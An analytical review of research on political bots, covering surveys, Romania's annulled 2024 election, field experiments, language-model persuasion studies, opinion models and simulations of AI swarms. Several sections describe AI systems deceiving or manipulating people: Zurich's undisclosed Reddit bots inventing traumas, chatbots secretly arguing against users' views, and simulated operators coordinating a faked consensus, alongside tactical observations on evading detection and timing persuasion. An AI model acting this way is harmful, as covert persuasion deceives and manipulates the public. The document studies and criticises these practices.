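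These studies don't cover everything bots do. A bot that inflates a like count may help an ordinary person's post spread, but a researcher who searches respondents' feeds for posts by known fake accounts would not count that post as exposure. An operator with software can also post far more than eighty employees can, so a tiny effect per post could add up if the extra posts reached new people. The findings apply even less to language-model bots, which can argue with thousands of people at once, because conversation may persuade people in ways that a passing tweet does not.

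Repeating the 2016 study for these newer bots would be hard. Researchers have lost free access to posts, and they can no longer reconstruct a feed from the accounts a person follows, as Eady and his co-authors did, because platforms now add so many posts from strangers. Researchers would instead need the platform's own logs or a recording of what appeared on each respondent's screen.

### Romania annuls an election

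In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election over claims of online interference, without any measurement of this kind. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who campaigned largely on TikTok, had come first in the opening round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote, after most polls had put him in single digits. President Klaus Iohannis released summaries of intelligence reports on 4 December. The court ruled two days later, when Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the second round.

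The intelligence summaries described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks before the vote, along with payments to influencers. They did not establish how many of the accounts were automated, and outsiders had no full list of the accounts to check. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that helped Georgescu. The court cited manipulation of voters, unequal treatment of candidates online and irregular campaign funding, but did not estimate how many votes any of this had changed.

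Fewer than 3,000 votes separated the second- and third-placed candidates, so a very small effect could have decided who faced Georgescu in the second round. But Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of third place, nearly 4% of all votes cast. To put him in the second round, the accounts and influencers would have had to win him roughly that many votes, or somewhat fewer if they took them from his two closest rivals. That would be a far larger effect than the American surveys found, though TikTok makes it easier for an unknown candidate to reach a mass audience because it shows people videos from accounts they have never followed.

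The authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 repeat election. George Simion, another nationalist, won about 41% of the vote in the first round but lost the runoff. His result suggests that many Romanians would have wanted a nationalist candidate even without the TikTok network, although anger at the annulment may have won him some of those votes.

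## What experiments with bots have found

In an experiment, the researcher decides who encounters a bot. Suppose 1,000 people agree to take part, and a computer randomly picks 500 to receive a bot's replies. Both halves will include roughly equal numbers of people who were already getting angry about politics, or who were about to change their minds anyway. If the two halves then answer a survey differently, by more than chance would explain, the bot caused the difference. The study of Extinction Rebellion tweets could not show that bots caused a difference, because its subjects chose for themselves whether to reply to one.

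Experimenters also avoid most of the problems with detecting bots, since they know which accounts are bots. But random assignment doesn't ensure that participants pay attention, and small experiments, like small surveys, miss small effects.

### Bots that people ignored

In March 2015, shortly before a British general election, Murthy, Powell and colleagues asked 12 volunteers to open new Twitter accounts and comment on three political broadcasts (*Bots and Political Influence*, 2016). They attached commercial bot software to half of the accounts. Every five minutes the software retweeted posts with the programme's hashtag and tried to follow as many as 100 of the people using it.

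Nobody retweeted or mentioned any of the accounts, with or without a bot. The accounts with bots gained slightly more followers, but the most successful of them finished with 12. Nearly 52,000 people tweeted about the largest of the three events, so a few newcomers had little chance of being noticed.

Murthy and colleagues concluded that influence takes money, expertise and established accounts. They added that some of the most effective bots run on hijacked accounts, which their universities' ethics rules would not have let them use. Their result shows what a novice with a small budget can expect, but it may not apply to an operator who has spent two years building an audience.

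*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment on Reddit, which used bots that announced themselves. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave fairly inexperienced users awards worth a dollar, which appear as a badge under the user's post. Some awards came from an account that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop", and others from an account that seemed to belong to a person. The accompanying message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. The experiment covered 2,442 posts and comments in nine groups, one of which got no award.

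Recipients wrote back to accounts that appeared human more often than to the bots, so at least some noticed who had sent the award. But no award made people post more over the next 12 hours. People who won a bot's lottery posted less than people who got nothing, wrote fewer words, and used a less positive tone.

The lottery result may be due to chance. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. Comparing eight kinds of award with no award on nine measures makes 72 comparisons, so three or four should be significant even if awards do nothing. The four that were significant were the three lottery results and a rise in votes for people whom an apparent human had praised for their morals. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for the number of tests but reported uncorrected figures, and they say the rise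 in votes disappears under a stricter test.

The finding that posting did not increase is easier to believe, though an earlier Reddit experiment with larger groups found that awards did encourage people to contribute. That experiment used anonymous awards and ran before Reddit overhauled its award system.

### Rebukes from strangers

Other accounts got a clearer response by telling people off. For *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) searched Twitter in August and September 2015 for white men who had aimed a particular racist slur at another user. He randomly assigned 242 of them to five groups, balanced by how anonymous their profiles were. Four groups received the same short message reminding them that such language hurts real people. The account that sent it had a cartoon picture of either a white man or a black man, and either at most ten followers or just over 500, which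 Munger had bought.

Only the rebuke from a white man with many followers clearly reduced the men's use of the slur. In the following week, their daily use fell by 0.26 more than in the group that received no message. The difference was 0.16 over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and it was no longer detectable after two months.

Munger calls these accounts bots, but he inspected each target's profile himself, and a troll could have sent the same message. The experiment therefore mostly shows what a false identity can do. It is also a rare test of bought followers. The white cartoon man with hardly any followers had no clear effect, which suggests that the fake followers helped. But each group had only about 50 men, and the less popular account also seemed to reduce the slurs slightly, so the difference between the two accounts could be due to chance.

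Rebukes sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. Among the 84 men who gave a real name or photograph, those rebuked by a bot posing as a black man with few followers used the slur more afterwards.

### Hearing it from several accounts

In *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media*, Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) tested whether ten accounts that post a message once have more effect than one account that posts it ten times. They used 39 bots that students at the Technical University of Denmark had built. The bots posed as people in the San Francisco area, and the team regularly checked with an early version of Botometer that they passed as human. By November 2014 the bots had about 25,000 followers in total, many of whom followed several bots. They then promoted eight hashtags, such as #getyourflushot and #turkeyface (for pictures of a turkey with a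 celebrity's face).

The researchers compared two explanations of who retweeted. In "simple contagion", every tweet a person sees has the same chance of persuading her to pass it on, no matter who posted it. If she sees each tweet with probability *q* and retweets any tweet she sees with probability *ρ*, then after *N* tweets the chance that she has retweeted is

1 − (1 − *ρq*)^*N*.

For example, with *q* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.05, ten tweets give a chance of about 9.6%, whether they come from one bot or ten. In "complex contagion", the chance depends on how many different accounts the user has seen posting the hashtag, and it rises steeply near some threshold.

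Complex contagion fitted the data better for every value of *q* that Mønsted and colleagues tried. A bot operator would therefore gain more by adding accounts than by making one account post more often. The hashtags were new, so followers were unlikely to have picked them up elsewhere first, which reduces a common source of confounding.

However, the researchers did not randomly assign how many bots each person followed. The bots tried to get everyone to follow them, and people who follow back any stranger would end up with the most bots in their feeds. Those people may also retweet most readily, in which case retweeting would rise with the number of bots even if hearing from several accounts made no difference. Retweeting a picture of a turkey also doesn't require anyone to express an opinion.

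### Paying people to follow a bot

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) paid participants to get them to attend to a bot's messages. In October 2017 the researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a randomly chosen part of each group $11 to follow a bot for a month. The participants did not know in advance that the bot would retweet 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side.

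To check whether people were reading the tweets, the researchers gave them a weekly quiz, worth up to $18 in all. The bot also posted a picture of an animal twice a day and deleted it before the quiz, so nobody could look it up.

Republicans who got the offer ended the month 0.12 points more conservative, on a seven-point scale, than Republicans who did not. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but by too little to distinguish from chance. Such bots would therefore have been somewhat useful to an operator trying to divide Americans, but not to one trying to convert Republicans. The experiment did not establish why the Republicans moved to the right. They may have been reacting to the liberal arguments, to the politicians who made them, or to seeing more politics that month.

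The 0.12 is an average over everyone who got the offer, including the 43% who turned it down. Dividing it by the share who accepted (0.12 / 0.57) gives an estimated effect on those people of about 0.21. Bail and colleagues report 0.19, using a model that also adjusts for other differences. For people who answered every quiz question correctly, they report 0.60.

The reported effect increased with compliance, but most of that increase comes from dividing the average effect by the share of people who complied. A smaller share always gives a larger number, and only 53 of the 316 Republicans, or 17%, answered every question. The method also assumes that the bot had no effect on the other 83%, many of whom followed it and read some of its tweets. If it affected them too, the estimate of 0.60 is too high.

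### Bots that never change their vote

*Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, which Alexander Stewart and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2019, describes a voting game with 2,520 human participants. Players could not scroll past the bots in the game, as people can on social media. Each player was assigned to one of two teams and earned the most if their own team won by a large enough majority, less if the other team did, and nothing if neither team did. Before the vote, each player could see how a few others intended to vote and could switch their own vote to the other team.

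A player whose team seems to be losing has a reason to switch, because a small reward is better than none. Stewart and colleagues added bots that always supported one team. A few bots, placed where the right players could see them, made the other team's prospects look worse than they were, and the results shifted towards the bots' team.

The experiment shows that bots can change a group's decision without making any argument, by misleading people about what others intend to do. This could also happen in an election when voters try not to waste their votes, for instance by abandoning a small party that seems to have no chance. But most voters have weaker reasons to follow the crowd than these players did, and they also learn about other people's intentions from opinion polls, friends and television, which a bot operator doesn't control.

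### Conversations with language models

Language models made it possible to test bots that argue. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved ratings by almost 12 points compared with a control group.

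Conversations with a model persuaded people more than a 200-word message written by the model, which some participants read instead. The conversations were 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more with another. The messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most effective instruction to a model was to supply facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. The researchers raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9 by having a second program choose its most persuasive reply at each turn. A bot operator can run such a model privately, where no AI company can refuse the work.

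In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied real elections. American participants rated the 2024 presidential candidates and then talked to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that a chat of about six minutes moved support by nearly 4 points out of 100, and that the models were particularly good at persuading Trump supporters to see Harris more favourably. David Rand, one of the researchers, told *Scientific American* that the effect was "a couple of percentage points", still much more than he would expect from campaign advertisements. The effects were larger among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles.

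These participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A bot that poses as an ordinary voter might be more persuasive, because people have no reason to be on guard, or less persuasive, because they may trust a stranger on X less than a chatbot.

A later experiment suggests another limit on bots that pose as people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still shifted people's views by nearly 5 points more.

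The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the models write at human length and speed, the models lost their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching, and both moved people by nearly 10 points. An account on X that answers every post instantly with 300 words of statistics will soon look like a bot. An operator who wants to avoid suspicion would have to give up much of the models' advantage in any single conversation, but could still run thousands of conversations at once.

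Most of the persuasion wears off. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. In the 2026 study, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3) after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A campaign seeking votes would therefore do best to hold its conversations shortly before polling day or keep repeating them.

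Propagandists can also use language models without holding conversations. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and Carl Ehrett, with Linvill and Warren, studied DCWeekly, a Russian-backed website that in September 2023 began using OpenAI's models to rewrite other outlets' articles. The site then published more and covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed people articles from before and after the change, and the newer ones were about as persuasive as the older ones.

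The rise in output comes from a before-and-after comparison, so the site may have expanded for other reasons too. The survey tested whether people found the articles convincing when shown them, not whether they would have chosen to visit DCWeekly. Even so, the study suggests that articles can be cheaper to produce without being less convincing, which matters to anyone who needs material for a large network of bots to post.

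### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested language-model bots on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. In some, the bot claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

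The team tested three kinds of comment: generic ones, personalised ones and imitations of comments that had earned deltas in the past. For the personalised comments, a second model guessed the poster's age, sex, politics and other traits from their earlier posts, and the bot adapted its argument to them. According to the team's draft paper, the personalised comments earned deltas about 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the imitations 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments. Personalisation made almost no difference, as in the British experiments.

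The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomly chose which kind of AI comment to post, but they took the human figure from the forum's ordinary comments, and many of the people who wrote those may have spent less than a minute on them. People who post on r/changemyview have also asked someone to change their mind, which most users of X have not. And users award deltas publicly, as a courtesy as well as to report a changed opinion. The draft's most striking claim is probably that nobody on the forum said they suspected AI had written the comments.

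The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would pursue legal action. The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to respect the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

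The researchers argued that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment, that they had read each comment before posting it, and that the public needs to know how persuasive such bots are before someone uses them maliciously. Asking for consent would spoil much other research on bots too. Munger did not ask the men in his study for consent or tell them about it afterwards, partly because he would have had to identify himself to people with a record of harassing strangers. He argued that a rebuke from a stranger is a normal part of using Twitter. Oda and colleagues did not ask for consent either, and they acknowledge "a mild form of deception", since software also ran their apparently human accounts.

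The Zurich researchers did things that the need for secrecy does not explain. Their bots invented traumas to win arguments, and the researchers falsely told the model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent. Oda and colleagues, by contrast, screened out posts on sensitive subjects, gave people a harmless badge, and decided against collecting more data because the awards did not seem to benefit anyone. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness with arguments from the same forum without posting anything there.

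Such an experiment can also make the forum's other members less trusting, and an ethics committee can easily miss this if it considers only the risk to each subject.

Researchers can keep some of the realism without hiding the whole experiment. They can recruit people who agree to take part and know that they may encounter persuasion, but not when or on what subject.

### From a paid conversation to a feed

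For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided the users into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks and then, as part of a survey, had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

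The single open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 1 point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The open conversation's effect was also about ten times as large on a more precise index of three questions, at 0.36 standard deviations compared with 0.034.

One reason is that 40% of the users in the hidden group never encountered the message. After five weeks only a third had encountered it, even though the researchers had picked a subject that could come up in many contexts and paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60%.

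The average effect on a population is the effect on those who engage multiplied by the share who engage. The table shows this calculation for the 21 points. The last column uses the same sample-size formula as for the surveys of voters, with each person interviewed once.

| Share who engage | Average shift among all users | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21 points | 90 |
| 60% | 12.6 points | 250 |
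| 10% | 2.1 points | 8,900 |
| 1% | 0.21 points | 890,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.021 points | 89 million |

An effect that is obvious among 90 paid participants is almost impossible to detect when one user in a hundred engages. However, an effect of 0.21 percentage points among 10 million users still amounts to 21,000 people.

Even this calculation overestimates the effect if "engaging" means only that the message reached someone. The message reached 60% of the users in the hidden group, which according to the table should have produced a shift of 12.6 points, but the measured shift was 1 point. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. People who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded.

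Timing probably explains part of the gap as well. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect minutes after it ended, whereas some users had last seen the hidden argument weeks before the final survey. Among users whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the hidden argument's effect was about 0.1 standard deviations. That is three times the overall figure but less than a third of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues warn that this comparison was not randomised.

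Hiding the persuasion did not fully work either. Users in the group with hidden persuasion were slightly more likely to say the service seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. People who get that impression of an account on X can block it.

A bot on social media has one advantage over this chatbot, which is that it can go to threads where people are already arguing about politics. But the people in those threads tend to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change. They can also scroll past the bot's posts, and nobody pays them to reply.

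Bots' posts also reach people who read an argument without joining in, and these silent readers could matter more than the people who reply. Suppose 1,000 people open a thread, ten of them argue with a bot and 200 read one of its posts to the end. If arguing moves a person by 10 points and reading by 7, as in the British experiments, the average shift is

(10 × 10 + 200 × 7) / 1,000 = 1.5 points,

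and the silent readers account for 1.4 of it. The 7 points, however, come from people who were taking part in a survey and had a 200-word message in front of them. Someone who glances at a two-line reply while waiting for a bus will probably move much less, and none of these experiments measured how much.

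## What models say a small number of bots could do

Experiments measure how a bot affects the people who encounter it, but they rarely follow what happens when those people talk to friends who have never seen a bot. Researchers explore this with opinion models, in which each simulated person, or agent, holds a view and changes it by a fixed rule after seeing other people's views. In their review *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) describe the field's aim as explaining large social patterns from the interactions of many fairly simple individuals, much as physicists do with particles.

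A researcher can run a model with and without bots and compare the results. Nobody can make this comparison in real life, but its accuracy depends on how closely the rule the simulated agents follow matches how people behave.

### People who average, bots that never change

In one of the oldest rules, which Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, people repeatedly replace their view with an average of the views around them. Later models added agents who never change their minds, and bots fit that role well because no reply will persuade them.

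In a simple version, views run from 0 to 1 and people start with an average of 0.5. Each person gives weight *a* to her own first view and 1 − *a* to what she sees. A share *p* of what she sees comes from bots, which all push the view 1, and the rest comes from other people. If people's average view is *m*, the next round brings it to

0.5*a* + (1 − *a*)[*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*].

Take *a* = 0.1 and *p* = 5%. In the first round people see an average of 0.525 and move to 0.5225. In the second they see the bots again, but they also see each other's slightly shifted views, and they reach about 0.542. The steps get smaller until the average settles at

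*m* = (0.5*a* + (1 − *a*)*p*) / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*p*),

which is about 0.66. The table gives the final average for other values.

| Weight on own first view (*a*) | Bots are 1% of what people see | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the bottom row, nothing holds people to their starting opinions, and only the bots never change theirs. Everyone therefore ends up agreeing with the bots, however few there are. This takes longer with fewer bots, as the average opinion reaches 0.99 after 77 rounds if bots supply 5% of what people see, and after 390 rounds if they supply 1%. A round has no set length in the model, so it could be an hour or a month.

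This model can support almost any conclusion about bots, depending on how stubborn people are assumed to be. With bots at 5%, lowering *a* from 0.5 to 0.1 moves the average further than quadrupling the bots would.

Another easy mistake is to set *p* to the bots' share of what accounts post instead of their share of what people see. In the invented example of 10,000 accounts sharing links, bots posted 31% of the tweets but only 1.3% of those that reached people's feeds. With *a* = 0.5, using 31% gives a final average of 0.62, while using 1.3% gives 0.506.

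Most of the persuasion in the chatbot experiments wore off within months, which suggests that people drift back towards their earlier views and that *a* is above zero. But *a* probably varies a great deal. The same person may be immovable on abortion and have no settled view on a tariff they have just heard of.

Committed humans also limit what bots can do. Suppose most people have *a* = 0, but 10% of what they see comes from humans who always hold view 1 and another 10% from humans who always hold view 0. If bots supply 5%, the average settles at 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6 instead of 1.

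### The same idea with real Twitter users

*Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues, 2018) applies a model of this kind to Twitter data. The researchers trained software to score each tweet's opinion from 0 to 1. They treated all bots, and users with very extreme average scores, as stubborn. In the model, everyone else's view settles at the average of the accounts they follow, weighted by how often each one posts. The researchers then removed the bots and recalculated these views. A later version of the paper covers three discussions.

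| | Users | Bots | Bots for and against | Effect of the bots on the average view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, 2016 debate | 77,563 | 396 (0.5%) | 260 for, 136 against | From 0.58 to 0.43, against Trump |
| Brexit, 2018–19 | 104,755 | 5,854 (5.6%) | 1,923 for, 3,931 against | Almost none |
| Yellow vest protests, 2019 | 40,456 | 4,874 (12%) | 3,383 for, 1,491 against | Large, for the protests |

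The Brexit result shows that many bots can have little effect in a model like this, though it is not evidence about the referendum, because the tweets date from more than two years after it. Adding accounts with fixed opinions moves the average only if their mix of views differs from the mix already there. About two-thirds of the Brexit bots opposed Brexit, as did 72% of the stubborn users, so the bots barely changed the mix. In the French data, by contrast, 93% of the stubborn users opposed the protests, while 69% of the bots supported them.

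In the American data, the bots pushed opinion away from Trump even though most of them supported him. Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues attribute this to different posting rates. The typical anti-Trump bot had posted 475 tweets, compared with 318 for the typical pro-Trump bot. When they gave every account the same posting rate, the bots shifted average opinion slightly towards Trump, from 0.23 to 0.25.

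That check is a reason to distrust the original result. Changing the posting rates lowered the average without any bots from 0.58 to 0.23, a drop more than twice as large as the supposed effect of the bots. The finding depends heavily on the assumption that an account that tweets twice as often has twice as much influence on its followers. In the Danish hashtag experiment, hearing from several accounts mattered more than hearing from one account several times, which suggests that the assumption is wrong.

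The model also fits the American data worst. Its predictions for individual users correlated at 0.43 with the opinions in their tweets, compared with 0.78 in the other two discussions. Even a perfect fit would not confirm the estimate of opinion without bots, because all the tweets in the data were posted while bots were present.

### Falling silent

Bots might change a debate without changing anybody's mind. According to a theory called the spiral of silence, people who think they are in the minority tend to keep quiet. That makes their side look smaller still, so more of its supporters go quiet.

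In a 2019 model by Björn Ross and colleagues, agents decide whether to speak by looking at what their contacts are saying, and one opinion eventually dominates. In a highly polarised network, bots making up as little as 2–4% of the participants could be enough to decide which opinion dominated in two cases out of three, depending on their position in the network and how densely it was connected.

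The bots' side won two times out of three. If the two sides start out equal, each would win about half the time without bots, so the bots would have raised their side's chances from about 50% to about 67%, which is well short of control. In the same model, the side of the best-connected agent won 60–70% of the time, so one very prominent person had about as much effect as all those bots.

*The influence of community structure on opinion expression* put agents with the same behaviour into networks divided into communities. When there were many small communities, agents with minority views seemed to find places where they could express them safely. Most platforms have many small communities, such as group chats and specialist forums, so it would probably be harder for a few bots to silence one side there than in a single well-mixed network.

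People who stop posting can still vote, so the more direct harm is that journalists, politicians and others who treat social media as an opinion poll could be misled. Votes could also change if people misjudge how others intend to vote, as the players in Stewart's voting game did.

### Why a quieter bot might reach more people

Researchers studying platform records have often found that bots have few human contacts. Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, argue that having few contacts could make bots more effective.

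One model has 144 agents in a ring, each linked to its 12 nearest neighbours. Each agent holds three beliefs, each with three possible values. One belief might be about whether the coronavirus came from an animal, a CIA weapons programme or a Canadian laboratory. At each step an agent passes one belief to a neighbour, who adopts it with a probability equal to the share of beliefs the two already have in common, so agents who agree on nothing do not influence each other.

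Keijzer and Mäs then added a single bot with a belief that nobody else held. Suppose Ann and Ben hold the same three beliefs. If the bot quickly changes all three of Ann's, she and Ben no longer have anything in common, and the bot's beliefs spread no further. If it has converted her only to the new belief, she and Ben still agree on the other two, and he has a two-in-three chance of adopting the new one when she passes it on.

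In Keijzer and Mäs's simulations, bots won over fewer agents when they had more contacts or posted more. When a bot sent 15% of all messages and was linked to very few agents, its belief reached 84% of the population, made up of 5% who were linked to it and 79% who were not. When it was linked to nearly everyone, the total was slightly lower at 77%, made up of 73% who were linked to it and 4% who were not. Keijzer and Mäs seem to describe the linked and unlinked figures as shares of each group, but they fit the other results only as shares of the whole population.

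The 84% figure is more surprising than the difference. One bot among 144 agents converts nearly all of them because they have no attachment to their original beliefs. The setup is much like the bottom row of the first table, except that these agents can stop listening to each other.

Keijzer and Mäs found that the effect mostly held in several other networks. It also held when agents sent each message to all their contacts at once, as people do on social media. The main exception was a bot linked only to the one-twelfth of agents with the fewest contacts, which did better when it posted more. Keijzer and Mäs still call the effect "a largely untested hypothesis".

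Keijzer and Mäs's prediction about posting rates is the opposite of the one in the Twitter model, where a bot that posts more always has more influence. The predictions differ because people in the Twitter model keep averaging a friend's view with everyone else's after it changes, while people in Keijzer and Mäs's model can stop listening to that friend. Keijzer and Mäs also assume that a single message from one account can change a belief. If people need to hear an idea from several accounts first, a lone bot with few contacts may never begin to spread it.

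If Keijzer and Mäs are right, the surveys of people who had Russian trolls' posts in their feeds could have missed an effect that spread through friends. But their argument is hard to refute if bots could have great influence even when few people see their posts and surveys find no effect. A fairer test would track a distinctive false belief from a bot's contacts to their friends, much as the Clemson team tracked the word "Cartier".

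Another model is about the quality of the posts that circulate rather than what people believe. In *Information Pollution by Social Bots* (2019), agents prefer to share good posts but can attend to only a few, so a bad post can displace a better one. Getting bots into enough people's networks did more damage than making their posts attention-grabbing, and targeting people at random did more damage than targeting the best-connected. Truong, Lou and colleagues extended this work in *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (2024).

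By that measure, the bots in the Catalan referendum were badly targeted, because they were aimed at the best-connected people. The need to get into enough networks is also less alarming than it sounds, because attracting real followers is often the hardest part, as the volunteers in Murthy's British experiment found.

### A faked consensus

Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI will remove many of the limits on older bots. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal in different voices, adapt to people's responses, operate across platforms and need little human supervision. Older botnets posted the same text at the same time, which made them easier to detect.

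The central worry is a faked consensus. People judge what is true or normal partly by what others think. A swarm of agents could join many separate communities, express the same view in each community's own language, and like each other's posts. Readers would see agreement among accounts that seem unrelated, and some would then repeat the view themselves, adding to the apparent agreement.

Agreement is evidence only if people reached their views separately. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each independent person is right 60% of the time. She sees 12 accounts supporting the claim and 8 rejecting it. The four extra supporters make the odds (0.6 / 0.4)⁴, or about 5 to 1, that it is true, so she should be about 84% confident. Now suppose one operator runs 10 of the 12 supporting accounts and would have supported the claim whether or not it was true.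 That leaves 2 independent supporters against 8 opponents, and her confidence should be about 8%.

The example assumes she takes all 20 accounts at face value. Someone who trusts only people she knows, or who suspects that many strangers online are fake, will be harder to fool.

Schroeder and colleagues say that they distinguish documented trends from projections, and they call the harms "conditional claims". The table separates the two.

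| | What they cite as documented | What they forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Language models have changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory settings | Swarms shift opinion across whole communities |
| Production | AI can increase the output of propaganda without making it less credible | One operator runs thousands of distinct personas |
| Adaptation | Software agents can now combine language models with memory, planning and communication | Swarms run millions of small tests and spread whatever works |
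| Elections | Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States | Manipulation becomes permanent and adapts as it goes |
| Training data | The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of sites that few humans visit | AI models absorb its stories and repeat them |

The left-hand column is good evidence that an operator could build much of a swarm, but it contains no case of a swarm changing a community's opinion, which is the hardest step to infer from the others. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that the Russian trolls of 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions. They link this partly to the cost and slow pace of human work, which AI could fix. But the trolls' posts also went mostly to people who already agreed with them, and cheaper posts won't change that unless the agents can get into other communities and gain attention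 there.

The Danish hashtag experiment gives the forecast some support, because a swarm of bots can easily expose people to the same message from several accounts. But people may want better reasons for changing their minds about a war than for sharing a hashtag.

In a later paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) write that there is still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply strategy, local knowledge and credible accounts while AI supplies translation and volume.

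The paper is about Africa, where about 36% of people used the internet in 2025. This limits how many people a swarm could reach directly, but those online include many of the journalists, officials and politicians who set the national agenda. If they mistake a faked consensus for public opinion, people who have never been online may hear it reported as such on the radio.

### Simulated people

Because swarms are hard to study on real platforms, researchers have begun to simulate them with language models that play both the operators and the public. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) assigned ten agents to promote a candidate and a hashtag to 40 ordinary agents. In one version, the ten knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third, they met regularly to propose strategies, which a separate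 agent ranked.

The ten operators coordinated almost as closely when they simply knew who their teammates were as when they held meetings. They reposted each other's material, wrote more alike and got the hashtag adopted sooner, although nobody had told them how to coordinate. This is useful evidence about how operators would behave, because a real swarm would also consist of language models. It is much weaker evidence about how the public would respond, because the 40 ordinary agents were language models too, with profiles based on real Twitter users. Half of them already agreed with the campaign, and operators made up a fifth of the simulated population.

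*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger simulation. Three members of the team also co-wrote the *Science* article on swarms. Each main test has 10,000 simulated civilians on an imitation social network. The researchers ran each test 13 times with 1,000 AI operators and 13 times without them, keeping everything else the same. One campaign tried to raise trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other tried to lower trust in public institutions.

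All three views moved in the intended direction. On a scale from 0 to 10, trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose 0.13 points more than without the operators, and trust in institutions fell 0.34 points more. About half of the civilians had a recorded interaction with an operator.

These numbers depend on how the researchers programmed persuasion. Whenever a civilian sees a relevant post, a language model rates how persuasive it is. The program multiplies that rating by the civilian's trust in the source, by a rate the researchers chose and by several other factors, and moves the civilian's view by the result. Doubling the chosen rate would roughly double the shift. Nothing in the formula pulls civilians back towards their original views, so it leaves out the stubbornness that matters so much in the averaging model. The language model, Gemma 4, also wrote the posts it rated.

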